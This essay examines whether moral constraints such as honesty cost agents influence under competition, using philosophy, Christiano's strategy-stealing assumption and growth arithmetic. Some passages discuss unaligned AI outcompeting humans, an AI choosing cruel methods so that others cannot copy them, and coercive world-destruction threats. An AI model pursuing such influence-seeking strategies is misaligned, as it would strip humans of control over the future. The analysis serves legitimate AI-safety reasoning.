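# Moral constraints as competitive handicaps

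## What does it mean for a moral constraint to lose a competition?

A moral constraint is a rule about how an agent may pursue its goals, whatever those goals are. Familiar examples are rules against lying, theft and unprovoked attack. An agent that keeps such a rule gives up options that a less scrupulous rival still has. Writers on politics, ethics and evolution have long worried that scrupulous agents therefore lose ground, and that their scruples become rarer as a result.

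Two drug companies each have $100 million and equally able staff, and both want to rid the world of malaria. One will not lie, steal or attack. The other will do any of these when it expects to gain. It overstates trial results to investors, copies a competitor's unpublished data, and pays someone to knock out a rival's servers. The companies are otherwise identical. If the unscrupulous company ends up owning most of the industry, a difference in goals can't explain it, because both have the same goal. Whether that happens depends on how often the company gains from such conduct and how often it gets caught.

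### A rule on one's own conduct

The standard philosophical account of such refusals comes from Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defended a minimal state on the basis of individual rights. Nozick distinguished two ways a moral theory can make room for rights. It can treat violations as bad and aim to minimize them, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". *Constraints on Action*, a University at Buffalo course module, contrasts this with treating rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done". An agent then pursues whatever goals it has, but only through actions that the constraints allow.

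A side constraint is a rule that forbids an agent to act in a certain way, even when the act would advance its own goals or, more surprisingly, prevent others from acting that way. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes a case in which five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim, and a sixth agent, Protagonist, can stop all five murders only by killing somebody else. If Protagonist's goal is to minimise murders, Protagonist should kill, because one murder is fewer than five. But a side constraint against murder forbids the killing, because it governs what Protagonist does and not how many murders occur, so Protagonist can obey it fully while five people die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), agents are to obey such norms, not to maximise how often they are kept.

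Nozick defends such a rule by appealing to the separateness of persons. Only individuals exist, with no larger social being that bears one person's loss and enjoys another's gain, so sacrificing one person uses them for the benefit of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that if A may kill B to stop W from killing X, Y and Z, then B and everyone else are available for use, and nobody is inviolable. According to Essential Scholars (2022), the constraints protect each person's capacity to form a life plan and act on it. The encyclopedia finds the argument suggestive but not compelling, which seems fair, because showing that B has no duty to be sacrificed does not show that A must never sacrifice B.

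*Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (Scheffler 1985) gives the best-known statement of the difficulty. An agent-centred restriction, as Scheffler roughly defines it, is one that it is at least sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would minimise total violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant effects. The difficulty is to explain how it can be rational to forbid such a violation. Philippa Foot had replied that "better state of affairs" has no clear ordinary sense when reaching that state involves an unjust act, so nobody who refuses to act unjustly can be accused of choosing the worse outcome. Scheffler answered that the puzzle arises without any talk of overall outcomes, from only a count of violations and the modest thought that violations are objectionable.

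Scheffler traced the apparent paradox of moral constraints to what he called maximising rationality, the principle that if you accept a goal, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then other things being equal you should take that option. This diagnosis matters outside philosophy because competition rewards results. When a company refuses the more effective option on moral grounds, the refusal will puzzle its shareholders for much the same reason that it puzzles a theorist of rational choice.

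### Refusals with a price

Few real refusals are as absolute as the one in the murder case. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but many deontologists (philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do) prefer a threshold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies in between. On a sliding scale, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. The standing objection is that nobody can say why the line should fall at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

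Nozick was less consistent here than the slogan about side constraints suggests. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* leaves open whether rights give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one of its chapters also lets agents cross some moral boundaries without consent if they compensate the people affected, so the constraint sets a condition on crossing rather than forbidding it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely" in Nozick's main discussion. The complaint has force, because showing that rights weigh a great deal does not show that nothing outweighs them.

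A scruple is any moral reluctance about means, whether an absolute side constraint or a strong preference that enough gain could outweigh. Suppose the honest drug company would tell a lie to gain more than $1 million. Then no single refusal costs it more than $1 million, while a company with an absolute rule could lose everything by refusing once at the wrong moment. Both companies refuse every lie worth less than $1 million, so they lose the same amount over a hundred small temptations.

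But the thresholds that philosophers discuss are measured in lives saved or disasters averted, not market share gained. A company that would lie to save a thousand people may still refuse to lie to save itself, and would then behave like an absolutist in ordinary business.

A constraint on means also differs from an aim that is merely expensive. Another drug company with the same $100 million and no scruples might want to cure malaria and also maintain a symphony orchestra. Paying for the orchestra may make it fall behind too, but it can put the orchestra off until it has won. A company can't put off a side constraint, because one that plans to become honest after crushing its rivals is not honest now. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy one agent can use to gain influence, an equally strong agent with other values has one that gains about as much. This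 assumption fits the orchestra company far better than the honest one.

### Machiavelli's version and Bostrom's

The worry about means is the older of the two. In chapter 15 of *The Prince*, written in the early sixteenth century, Machiavelli warned that a man who always tries to act as virtuously as he talks "soon meets with what destroys him among so much that is evil". A prince who wants to keep power must therefore know how to do wrong, and do it when necessary. In chapter 18, Machiavelli applies this to promises, arguing that the princes who achieved great things thought little of keeping their word and overcame those who had relied on it. His main example is Pope Alexander VI, who he says deceived people constantly and always found more people to deceive.

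This is thin evidence, because Machiavelli chose the examples and the chapter doesn't count the deceivers who failed. The advice is also more qualified than its reputation suggests. "If men were entirely good this precept would not hold," Machiavelli writes, so how much good faith handicaps a prince depends on whom he is competing with. The prince should seem merciful, faithful and upright, and should not depart from the good where he can avoid it. In chapter 17, Machiavelli tells the prince above all to leave other people's property alone, because men forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of an inheritance. Of the honest company's three refusals, *The Prince* therefore treats the refusal to lie as dangerous and something close to the refusal to steal as prudent. Constraints can differ greatly in how much they handicap those who keep them, and some may not be a handicap at all.

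Five centuries later, the worry extended to ends as well as means. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticized what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that because evolution has so far produced ever more complex and worthwhile forms of life, it will go on doing so. He described two ways it might not, both set in a future where people can upload their minds, running them as software and copying them at will.

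In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, uploads begin to buy mental functions from specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Some prefer to keep these functions for themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and eventually lose out. The resulting society could be rich and technically brilliant but have no conscious members, so its wealth would benefit no one. In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but the activities that make life worth living are no longer economically worthwhile. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship are replaced by ceaseless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

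The losers in these stories, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, fall behind because they spend resources on things they value that don't help them compete, not because they refuse to lie or steal. They resemble the company with the orchestra, but postponement is riskier for them, since an upload that gives up its consciousness until the race is over may leave nobody behind who wants it back. Side constraints are open to the same pressure as these aims, because competition works against any aim or constraint that slows an agent's growth, whatever its moral standing.

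Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome. He sees no strong reason for or against assuming that the future will reward these traits, and argues only that confidence in a good outcome is misplaced. If the bad course turns out to be the default, his remedy is a single world-level authority able to change what competition rewards.

### What counts as losing

We can measure whether one set of values is losing to another by comparing their shares, where a share is the fraction of total resources or influence held by agents with a given set of values. Selection is a change in shares that occurs because some agents grow, survive or are copied more than others. It can happen without fighting or argument. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women bear nine children on average, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have chosen not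 to have children. If children tend to share their parents' values, Hutterite values will gain share relative to the movement's even if the two groups never meet.

A company's share of resources can fall even as its resources grow. Suppose the honest drug company grows from $100 million to $200 million while its rival grows from $100 million to $600 million. The honest company's resources have doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to a quarter. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which a type of agent can be outcompeted. It may run out of resources and go extinct, or it may continue in undiminished numbers as a shrinking fraction of the whole.

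Which of these is worrying depends on what the resources are for. If the honest company wants to treat patients, its $200 million treats twice as many as its $100 million did. If the contest is over something fixed in quantity, such as land or a majority on the body that writes the industry's rules, the share is what counts. Bostrom regards even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the winners use up resources that could have served something better. But he concedes in the same paper that agents with no worthwhile inner life, such as property-owning robots that feel nothing, could be good to have around if they enlarge the total enough.

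A constraint can lose share in four ways. The simplest is that its holders die out, as when an honest company goes bankrupt or Machiavelli's virtuous prince loses his state and his life. The holders can also survive but grow more slowly than their rivals. The amount by which a constraint lowers its holder's growth rate is its handicap, and even a small handicap adds up if it lasts.

The holders may also abandon the constraint. After losing its third contract to a liar, the honest company starts to lie. It keeps its money and staff, and the industry has as many companies as before, but the honest share has fallen from half to none. Machiavelli in effect advised princes to do this to avoid ruin. Bostrom notes that powers expecting to lose may cut back on what they value before anyone has overtaken them, and that some agents may last only by keeping their better inclinations "perpetually suppressed".

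Finally, successors may not inherit the constraint. The founders who refused to lie retire, and the board picks new managers for their sales figures. On Bostrom's account, values persist over the long run only if their holders neither die nor change their minds, or else pass the values on undiluted. Any losses must be offset by an equal number of converts. A constraint can disappear this way without pressure from a rival, though a rival makes it more likely that the new managers won't mind lying.

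A moral constraint can lose because its holders die out or grow slowly, which is selection in the strict sense. It can also lose because its holders abandon it. Abandonment is a change of mind and leaves different evidence, so a researcher who checked only which firms survived would miss it.

None of the four shows that the value was a mistake. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but its victory would still not be good. Competition sometimes exposes a false belief about the world, as when a company with a wrong theory of malaria wastes its money on useless drugs, but it does not test whether lying to investors is wrong.

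A strict side constraint also doesn't require its holder to ensure that the constraint survives. Suppose the honest company could save honesty in its industry by telling one lie that would put its dishonest competitors out of business. It would then be in Protagonist's position, able to prevent many violations by committing one. If its goal is for honesty to prevail, it has a reason to tell the lie. But a strict side constraint against lying forbids it, and the company would still be complying with that constraint if the share of honest firms fell to zero.

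## Why might refusing a strategy cost influence?

A company that funds an orchestra can use the same methods as its rivals and pay the musicians later. A moral constraint becomes a handicap when it rules out copying rivals' methods in this way. Much of the thinking about when copying works comes from AI safety, where researchers asked whether humans could keep their share of influence over the future while competing with AI systems that have other goals.

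### Ninety-nine groups against one

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The humans split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. Each group then seeks influence the same way the AI does, and just as effectively. All hundred competitors are now in the same position, so each should expect to end up with 1%, which leaves humans with 99%.

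The argument depends mostly on the strategy-stealing assumption, here the claim that each group can do as well as the AI. The assumption concerns flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use can be decided later. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips will first need money, computers and land. A group of humans who don't yet know what they want from the distant future can gather the same things and decide later. In Christiano's illustration, an AI working for humans follows the paperclip AI's plan exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

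"Stealing" is a slightly unfortunate word for this. When a commenter objected that an AI might follow a plan too subtle for humans to observe or understand, Christiano replied that the humans' own AI runs the same search procedure the other AI used to find its plan, so nobody has to watch the other AI and imitate it. Keeping the plan secret therefore doesn't protect it.

### What the symmetry needs

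Christiano's step from equal groups to equal shares comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves a version of it. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize. The shares always add up to one, so one side's gain is another's loss. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares, so results depend on what the players do and not on who they are.

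Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided it knows how the other players will choose. The coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposition, and every team independently follows the opposition's policy. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the opposition. These k equal shares can't add up to more than the whole prize, so the opposition gets at most 1/k of it on average. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's figures of 99 groups and 99%.

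The guarantee is less exact than it may look. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, everyone who picks the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who pick the less common colour split the money. Two partners who always pick different colours will beat the other three, whatever those three do. Two of the three can copy the pair, but the third player's losses then pay for the pair's winnings. This problem doesn't arise with Christiano's 99 groups, because they divide evenly.

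The other conditions are harder to meet in practice. All players must have the same actions available, and those actions must work equally well for everyone. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so copying a rival means copying how it fits its plan to its circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

The prize must also be fixed in size. Christiano thinks this is roughly true of the long-run future, because the resources of distant stars don't depend on what we do now, and our decisions shift the date of settling space by only decades, which is very short on astronomical timescales. But he says the assumption could fail if 1% of agents credibly threatened to destroy the world unless they got half of it, because the other 99% would have too much to lose to copy the threat. He has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but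 says it could be a big deal.

### Choosing from a smaller set

A side constraint breaks the symmetry between players even when the prize is fixed, because they no longer choose from the same actions. If the AI's policy is to lie to investors whenever lying helps it, an honest group can't follow that policy. Taylor's proof therefore fails at the step where each team adopts its opponent's policy.

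If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, an agent that refuses some acts can't gain more influence than it could by choosing from every act available to it, because the permitted acts are all among those available. It can gain just as much if one of the most effective acts is permitted, but it gains less if they are all forbidden.

The honest drug company from the previous section can expect $14 million from its best honest option, a new clinical trial, or $20 million from overstating its existing results. Refusing to lie costs it only $6 million, because it can still run the trial. If investors would probably discover the lie, reducing its expected value to $8 million, an unscrupulous company would run the trial too, and honesty would cost nothing. If lying beats the best honest option in one decision out of ten, by $6 million each time, honesty costs an average of $600,000 per decision.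 So a constraint costs a lot when the forbidden act is often the best option and has no good substitute.

The effect of a loss like this on the final shares depends on the contest. A single round of cheating does little damage to a large honest majority unless the cheating is extremely effective. Suppose a hundred equal companies divide a fixed market in proportion to their appeal to customers. If one company doubles its appeal by lying, it takes a little under 2% of the market, and the 99 honest companies together keep just over 98% instead of 99%. To take half the market, it would have to be 99 times as appealing as each of the others.

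AI companies already sell systems that choose from a deliberately narrowed set of options. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studied how training a model towards values such as safety and honesty affects its business advice. Park gave models 20 decisions with two options each and tested whether changes in the context, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, could make them switch their recommendation. After this training, a version of Meta's Llama model was much less able to switch than before, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

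By Park's measure, reversing a recommendation that a model makes 99% of the time takes about three times as large a shift as reversing one that it makes 90% of the time. A company that buys such a model can't remove the limit with better instructions. It is unclear whether this hurts the company, because Park measured the range of recommendations and not the profits of the firms that follow them. Some of the lost recommendations may also have been bad ones.

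The argument from a smaller set holds only if everyone else behaves the same way whether or not the agent is constrained, and often they won't. If investors know that the honest company never overstates its results, they may fund it without an expensive audit, and the trial that was worth $14 million may now be worth $22 million. The company still can't do better than an unconstrained company in the same situation, but its constraint has put it in a better situation. A constraint that works this way is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes some of an agent's options so that others can rely on what it will do. But a constraint can also lead others to treat the agent worse, since a rival that knows a company will never retaliate has less reason to leave it alone.

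### Christiano's concession

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and moral constraints fall under the last, "other preferences". He begins that item with a simpler fact, that people care about things besides long-run influence. If an AI has 1% of resources and spends it all on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority might reverse, for instance by taxing those who save.

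He then considers preferences about how to acquire resources, and concedes that "an agent without such scruples could potentially pull ahead". He thinks strong preferences of this kind probably do violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. This is a large concession because humans who notice that they are spending too much on comfort can save more, but a scruple applies to the saving itself and may apply again at every later opportunity.

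Christiano nonetheless expects the effect to be small, because he thinks our short-term preferences will mostly be compatible with defending ourselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident about this. This is plausible for many scruples. A company can refuse to poison its rivals' staff and still build excellent laboratories. But Christiano is giving an estimate rather than an argument, and it is weakest for rules against deception and attack, because those rules restrict how one gathers and defends resources. He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with, partly because he also expects that a majority could simply stop a minority from doing something bad.

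In the comments, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the idea, suggested that the most effective way to gain resources might involve enormous numbers of computer processes that suffer. An agent that cares about suffering would have to do without them. Dai added that an unaligned AI might even choose such a method on purpose, so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano answered that it wasn't clear to him whether this was possible. A rival that deliberately chose a cruel method would handicap itself unless that method was nearly as good as the best humane one.

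### What agreement can fix

Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't remove this disadvantage. At present, a developer who wants an AI to pursue good ends may be at a disadvantage because goodness is hard to specify or measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to maximise clicks than to improve people's lives. Better engineering might eliminate that disadvantage. But if an AI perfectly shared the values of owners who refuse to lie and steal, it would refuse too, and would compete under the same restriction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction, and counts deontological constraints among the disadvantages that come from the content of good values rather than the difficulty of building them into a machine.

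Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways competition can go badly that people often confuse. In negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off than under an available agreement. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, so both gain from a treaty that each can trust the other to keep, though such treaties are hard to arrange. When the strategy-stealing assumption fails, by contrast, one side has an advantage that the other can't copy, and may not want to give it up.

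The extreme case is an agent with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Most agents would gladly stop wasting resources on a race if their rivals stopped too, but this agent would gain nothing from a treaty against waste because it values burning the resources for its own sake.

Competing with a dishonest company falls somewhere between the arms race and the locusts. Suppose two companies can each run a smear campaign against the other. If neither does, they make $50 million each. If both do, they make $40 million each. If only one does, it makes $70 million and its victim makes $20 million. Two unscrupulous companies would both run campaigns, and each would gain $10 million from an enforceable agreement to stop.

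If one company is honest and the other still smears it, the honest company makes $20 million and its rival makes $70 million. The honest company can't offer to stop smearing in return for the rival's doing the same, because it never started, but it could pay the rival to stop. The campaign destroys $10 million of joint profit, so if the honest company paid the rival $25 million to stop, it would finish with $25 million and the rival with $75 million. Both would be better off than before, but the honest company would still be far behind. If the smear had only moved money from one company to the other, no deal would leave both better off. An agreement can therefore recover the profit that the competition wastes, but it can't by itself close the gap created by one company's refusal to smear.

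### Expanding with care

Concern about the side effects of growth can slow an agent down, much as a rule against lying can. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler argues that some values make their holders more inclined to expand into space, so we should expect these values to be more common among the most powerful civilisations. The selection could happen between civilisations, as the more expansive ones take more territory, or within one civilisation, as its more expansive members come to control more of it. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would matter far more, unless some early event fixes the civilisation's values before the competition ends.

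The obvious reply is that patient agents can expand first and pursue their values later. Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". He accepts that it has force for agents that aim to fill the universe with happy lives, but thinks it works badly in another case.

Suppose two groups are competing for the same planet or solar system. Both value happiness, but the humane group also regards suffering as bad, while the other regards nothing as bad. The humane group estimates that expanding as fast as possible would cause, say, two units of suffering for every ten units of value created. Buhler calls this ratio, here 0.2, the group's disvalue penalty. The other group's penalty is zero however much suffering it causes, because it doesn't count suffering as a loss. So only the humane group has a reason to slow down and take precautions.

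Suppose a humane group and its rival are competing for 1,000 stars, each of which yields one unit of happiness whoever holds it. If both expand at full speed, they each get 500 stars and cause 100 units of suffering. If the humane group takes precautions, it halves the suffering per star on its own stars, but the delay means it loses 100 stars to its rival. It then holds 400 stars with 40 units of suffering, while its rival holds 600 with 120. Total suffering falls from 200 to 160 and total happiness is unchanged, so the humane group has done better by its own standards, but its share of the stars has fallen from 50% to 40%.

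A group that declines to race for territory because it wants to reduce suffering can lose share to its rivals without making a mistake. Since reducing suffering is its aim and not a side constraint, it could still decide to race if more territory now would let it prevent more suffering later. A group with a strict rule against causing suffering couldn't race for that reason if racing would cause suffering.

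Buhler's case therefore depends on how much of the caution can be postponed, and he gives several reasons why some of it can't. Computer processes that suffer might be useful during the expansion, and a group that delayed preventing that suffering would act after it had happened. A group that wants to avoid terrible wars with other civilisations has to prepare before it meets them. It must also guard early against someone corrupting its values, because an agent built to care about suffering could do exceptional harm if its goals were altered.

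These are good reasons to think about suffering early, but doing so need not slow expansion. A civilisation with vast resources could have some of its minds work on safeguards while the rest built ships. The delay is serious only if the safeguards hold up the launch or require slower methods of production.

The size of the effect also depends on how many routes lead to advanced technology, as a commenter on Buhler's post pointed out. A civilisation that refuses one route loses little if it can take another, but it never develops the technology if every route includes a step that involves mass suffering. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Buhler considers his general thesis trivially true but is uncertain how strong the selection would be. Another commenter guessed that it would be weak, partly because the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average,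 but not drastically so.

### Constraints on the other side

A bad agent might also have constraints, such as absolute rules or fragile dependants to protect. In a question session with Carlsmith, an audience member objected that many of the supposed asymmetries could just as easily handicap agents with bad values, and Carlsmith largely agreed. Anyone who wants to show that good values can lose is free to choose the rival, and some possible set of values will nearly always have an advantage.

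A company that will lie to anyone but refuses on principle to hire women excludes half the available talent, and it may well lose to an honest company that hires the best applicants. Each company can do things that the other can't, so the argument from a smaller set of options doesn't show which has the advantage. That argument applies only when one company has every option the other has, plus others.

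The objection therefore weakens the general claim that goodness loses, but the honest company is still at a disadvantage if a rival without such rules appears. Whether one does depends on how varied the competitors are and how intense the competition is. Dan Hendrycks's evolutionary argument about AI systems concerns these conditions.

Having no rules can also be a disadvantage for an agent with poor judgement. The argument from a smaller set depends on each agent finding the best act available to it. Suppose the unscrupulous drug company believes its lie will bring in $20 million when the lie's true expected value is $8 million. It tells the lie, while the honest company runs the trial and makes $14 million. A rule against lying protects a company that habitually overrates its chances of getting away with lies. The benefit shrinks as the rival's judgement improves, so it is small against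 a highly intelligent rival.

A capable agent with no scruples, such as an unscrupulous company, can also tell the truth, keep its promises and treat its staff well whenever that is profitable. An honest company therefore gains no lead from good conduct that is profitable in itself. But the unscrupulous company can't easily earn people's justified trust that it would behave the same way when cheating was more profitable.

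## How much does a small handicap matter in the long run?

A constraint that lowers a company's annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to spot in its accounts. Over a century the company would lose a few points of market share, and over ten thousand years it could lose nearly all of it. The size of the loss depends on how long the growth lasts and on whether the competitors are compounding what they own or spreading into empty territory.

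### The arithmetic of shares

Take two groups whose resources grow exponentially, one at a rate g and the other at g − s, where s is the handicap. Let R be the constrained group's holdings divided by its rival's. After t years,

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−st)

The common growth rate g cancels out, so the logarithm of R falls by s every year, however rich the groups are. The constrained group's share of the total is R/(1 + R).

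If s is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, a year and the constrained group starts with 99% of everything, R starts at 99 and its natural logarithm at about 4.6. The logarithm falls to zero, when the groups are equal, after about 4,600 years, and to −4.6, when the constrained group has 1%, after about 9,200. With a handicap of a full percentage point, these times are about 460 and 920 years.

The early decline is easy to miss. The constrained group still has 97.3% after 1,000 years and drops to 90% after about 2,400. It then falls to 50% over the next 2,200 years.

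Ethical rules have cost Norway's very large sovereign wealth fund close to a tenth of a percentage point of return a year. The fund invests the country's oil and gas income, and the law bars it from owning certain companies, including those that make nuclear weapons or land mines. *Norway's $1 trillion wealth fund earned less money due to ethical considerations* (Arab News) puts the cost of all the fund's ethical exclusions at 1.6 percentage points of total return between 2006 and 2017. *ESG strategy hits Norway's sovereign wealth fund* (Goh, 2018) reports that excluding companies for their products, such as tobacco, cost 2.4 points over the period, or 0.1 a year. The exclusions for bad conduct must therefore have raised returns slightly.

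Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025), in *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions*, estimate that the excluded stocks earned a premium of about 5% a year. The cost to the fund can still be tiny, because a 5% premium on stocks that would otherwise have made up 2% of the portfolio comes to 0.1 percentage points a year. A constraint's handicap is roughly the advantage of the forbidden options multiplied by the share of one's business they would have made up.

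A rule can do 4,600 years of damage only if it lasts that long. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* records that interim guidelines replaced the fund's exclusion rules in 2025, after a political dispute over Norway's policy on Palestine. The Council still passes information about companies to the central bank but no longer recommends excluding them. The rules changed within twenty years of the start of the return figures, long before a tenth of a point could have made much difference to anyone's share.

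### When growth stops

If growth ends after T years and everyone can keep what they have, the handicap multiplies R by e^(−sT) and then has no further effect. With a handicap of 0.1 points, the constrained group's share falls as follows.

| Years of growth | Starting from 50% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.5% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 26.9% | 97.3% |
| 4,600 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 9,200 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

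A century of this handicap does as much harm as losing 9.5% of one's holdings in a single day. Unlike that one-time loss, the handicap continues for as long as growth does.

It may be better, though, to measure the time in economic doublings than in years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, notes that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that another transition this century could cut that to two weeks. If a constraint lowers a group's growth rate to 98% of its competitors' rate, a group that starts with 99% of the economy falls to half after about 330 doublings, which would take 5,000 years at the present pace and less than 13 years at the faster one.

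The rival also couldn't double its holdings 330 times. That would multiply them by about 10^100, while *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how quickly an advanced civilisation could settle the universe, puts the number of stars within reach at around 10^22. If the rival's holdings grow by a factor of 10^22 and then stop, a group that loses 2% of its growth rate falls only from 99% of all holdings to 97.3%, or from half to 26.6%. A group that loses a fifth of its growth rate falls from half to about 0.004% over the same period. Growth would therefore probably stop before a slight handicap destroyed a large majority, but not before a severe one did.

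This bound fails if selection continues after growth ends. Agents may still conquer one another, or die and be replaced by those that copy themselves fastest, so shares of the fixed total can keep shifting indefinitely.

### Making up the difference by saving

A group's growth rate is its return multiplied by the fraction of that return it reinvests. An unscrupulous company that earns 5% and reinvests 80% of it grows at 4% a year. An honest company that earns 4.5% can match it by reinvesting about 89%.

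To keep its share, the honest company has to reinvest 89% of its earnings instead of 80%, which leaves it half as much to spend as the unscrupulous one. On $100 million, the unscrupulous company earns $5 million and has $1 million left after reinvesting, while the honest company earns $4.5 million and has $500,000 left. If both spend that money on treating malaria patients, the honest company treats half as many for now. A smaller handicap makes much less difference. If honesty lowers the return only to 4.9%, the company needs to reinvest 81.6% and has about $900,000 left to spend.

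There is also a limit to how much saving can offset the handicap. An honest company that reinvests everything grows at 4.5%, so it can keep up only with rivals that earn 5% and reinvest 90% or less. It falls behind a rival that earns 5% and reinvests everything, and competition tends to favour such rivals. Saving therefore helps against opponents who want to enjoy their money, but not against those with locust-like values, who use money only to grow.

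### Spreading into empty space

Nothing travels faster than light, and the territory a group can reach grows only with the cube of the distance, so exponential growth is a poor model of settling space. This helps the slower group a great deal if each side has its own region to expand into. A front that moves 1% slower covers about 3% less volume (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). If both groups start equal, the slower one holds 49.2% of the settled volume however long the expansion lasts.

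Two groups spreading from neighbouring stars will expand into the same region, and the faster one can get ahead of the other. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012) studied the same problem in yeast in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*. They put drops of mixed baker's yeast on a dish. Most of the cells were an ordinary strain, and a few were a mutant that grew faster because it had lost the mating system that slows growth. These cells can't move by themselves, and only those at the colony's edge have enough food to grow, so the interior records which strain was at the edge at each moment. Patches of the mutant fan out as the colony grows.

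The explanation rests on the border between the two strains. While the slower strain advances straight outwards, the faster one covers a slightly longer distance in the same time. It can therefore grow outwards at a slant, gaining ground sideways without falling behind. If v₁ and v₂ are the faster and slower speeds, then by the time the colony has grown from radius R₀ to radius r, each border has swung through an angle of

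φ = √((v₁/v₂)² − 1) × ln(r/R₀)

This curve is a logarithmic spiral, the shape of a nautilus shell. When one strain is 1% faster, the square root is about 0.14, so the border moves sideways at 14% of the slower strain's forward speed, a surprisingly large effect for such a small advantage. But the border's angle grows only with the logarithm of the radius. Each doubling of the radius swings each border by the same 5.6 degrees, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The borders meet on the far side and enclose the slower strain only after the radius has grown about four-billion-fold. With a 10% advantage, they meet after a 950-fold expansion.

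The derivation assumes that both strains advance at constant speeds and that neither can enter ground the other holds. Once the colonies were growing steadily, the borders closely fitted the predicted spirals. But Korolev and colleagues estimated the mutant's advantage at 23% from the spirals and 17% from colonies that collided. A strain's speed when it grows alone also doesn't always decide the outcome. *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* describes a bacterial strain that was slower alone but sped up beside a competitor, which gave it the advantage.

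The second assumption may not hold for spacecraft. Space between stars is nearly empty, so a fast probe might fly past its rival's settlements and claim the stars beyond them. The yeast researchers' formula for two colonies that start apart fits this case better than it fits yeast, because it assumes the faster colony can reach the far side of the slower one in a straight line. The slower group then ends up with a ball of territory, and the faster one takes everything outside it.

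The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far any group can spread, and Sandberg puts that limit at the equivalent of about 15 billion light-years. The table assumes that the groups start ten light-years apart and spread until they reach that limit. In the third column, 180 degrees would mean that the faster group had completely enclosed the slower one.

| Speed gap | Volume lost with separate territories | Swing of each border if rivals can't cross | Radius of the slower group's ball if rivals can fly past |
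|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 172° | 500 light-years |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 1.7° | 5 million light-years |
| One in a trillion | Almost nothing | 0.002° | 5 trillion light-years, more than anyone can reach |

A 1% handicap is therefore trivial in the first case and ruinous in the other two. A handicap of one in a million is ruinous only if rivals can fly past.

A group's wealth before it launches probes to other stars may matter more than anything that happens afterwards. Sandberg considers two groups that have the same technology, start from the same place, and know each other's plans. The richer group can aim at every target the poorer one aims at, put more energy into each probe, and arrive first everywhere. On those assumptions, a group whose moral constraints have left it with 49% of the solar system gets none of the other stars.

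The poorer group can respond by launching secretly, or by gathering fuel nearby before heading further out. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by flying directly, but can get there in 214 by harvesting nearby stars first. It arrives first only because the richer group doesn't do the same. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both groups can reach that speed, extra resources no longer help.

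### Leaving unclaimed things alone

Some groups might refuse to compete for other stars at all, because they think it wrong to take what nobody owns or because they want to leave them to whatever life may arise there. Imagine two groups that each hold half of one solar system in a galaxy of ten billion stars. One refuses to claim anything new, and the other claims the rest. The first group ends up with about one part in twenty billion of the galaxy.

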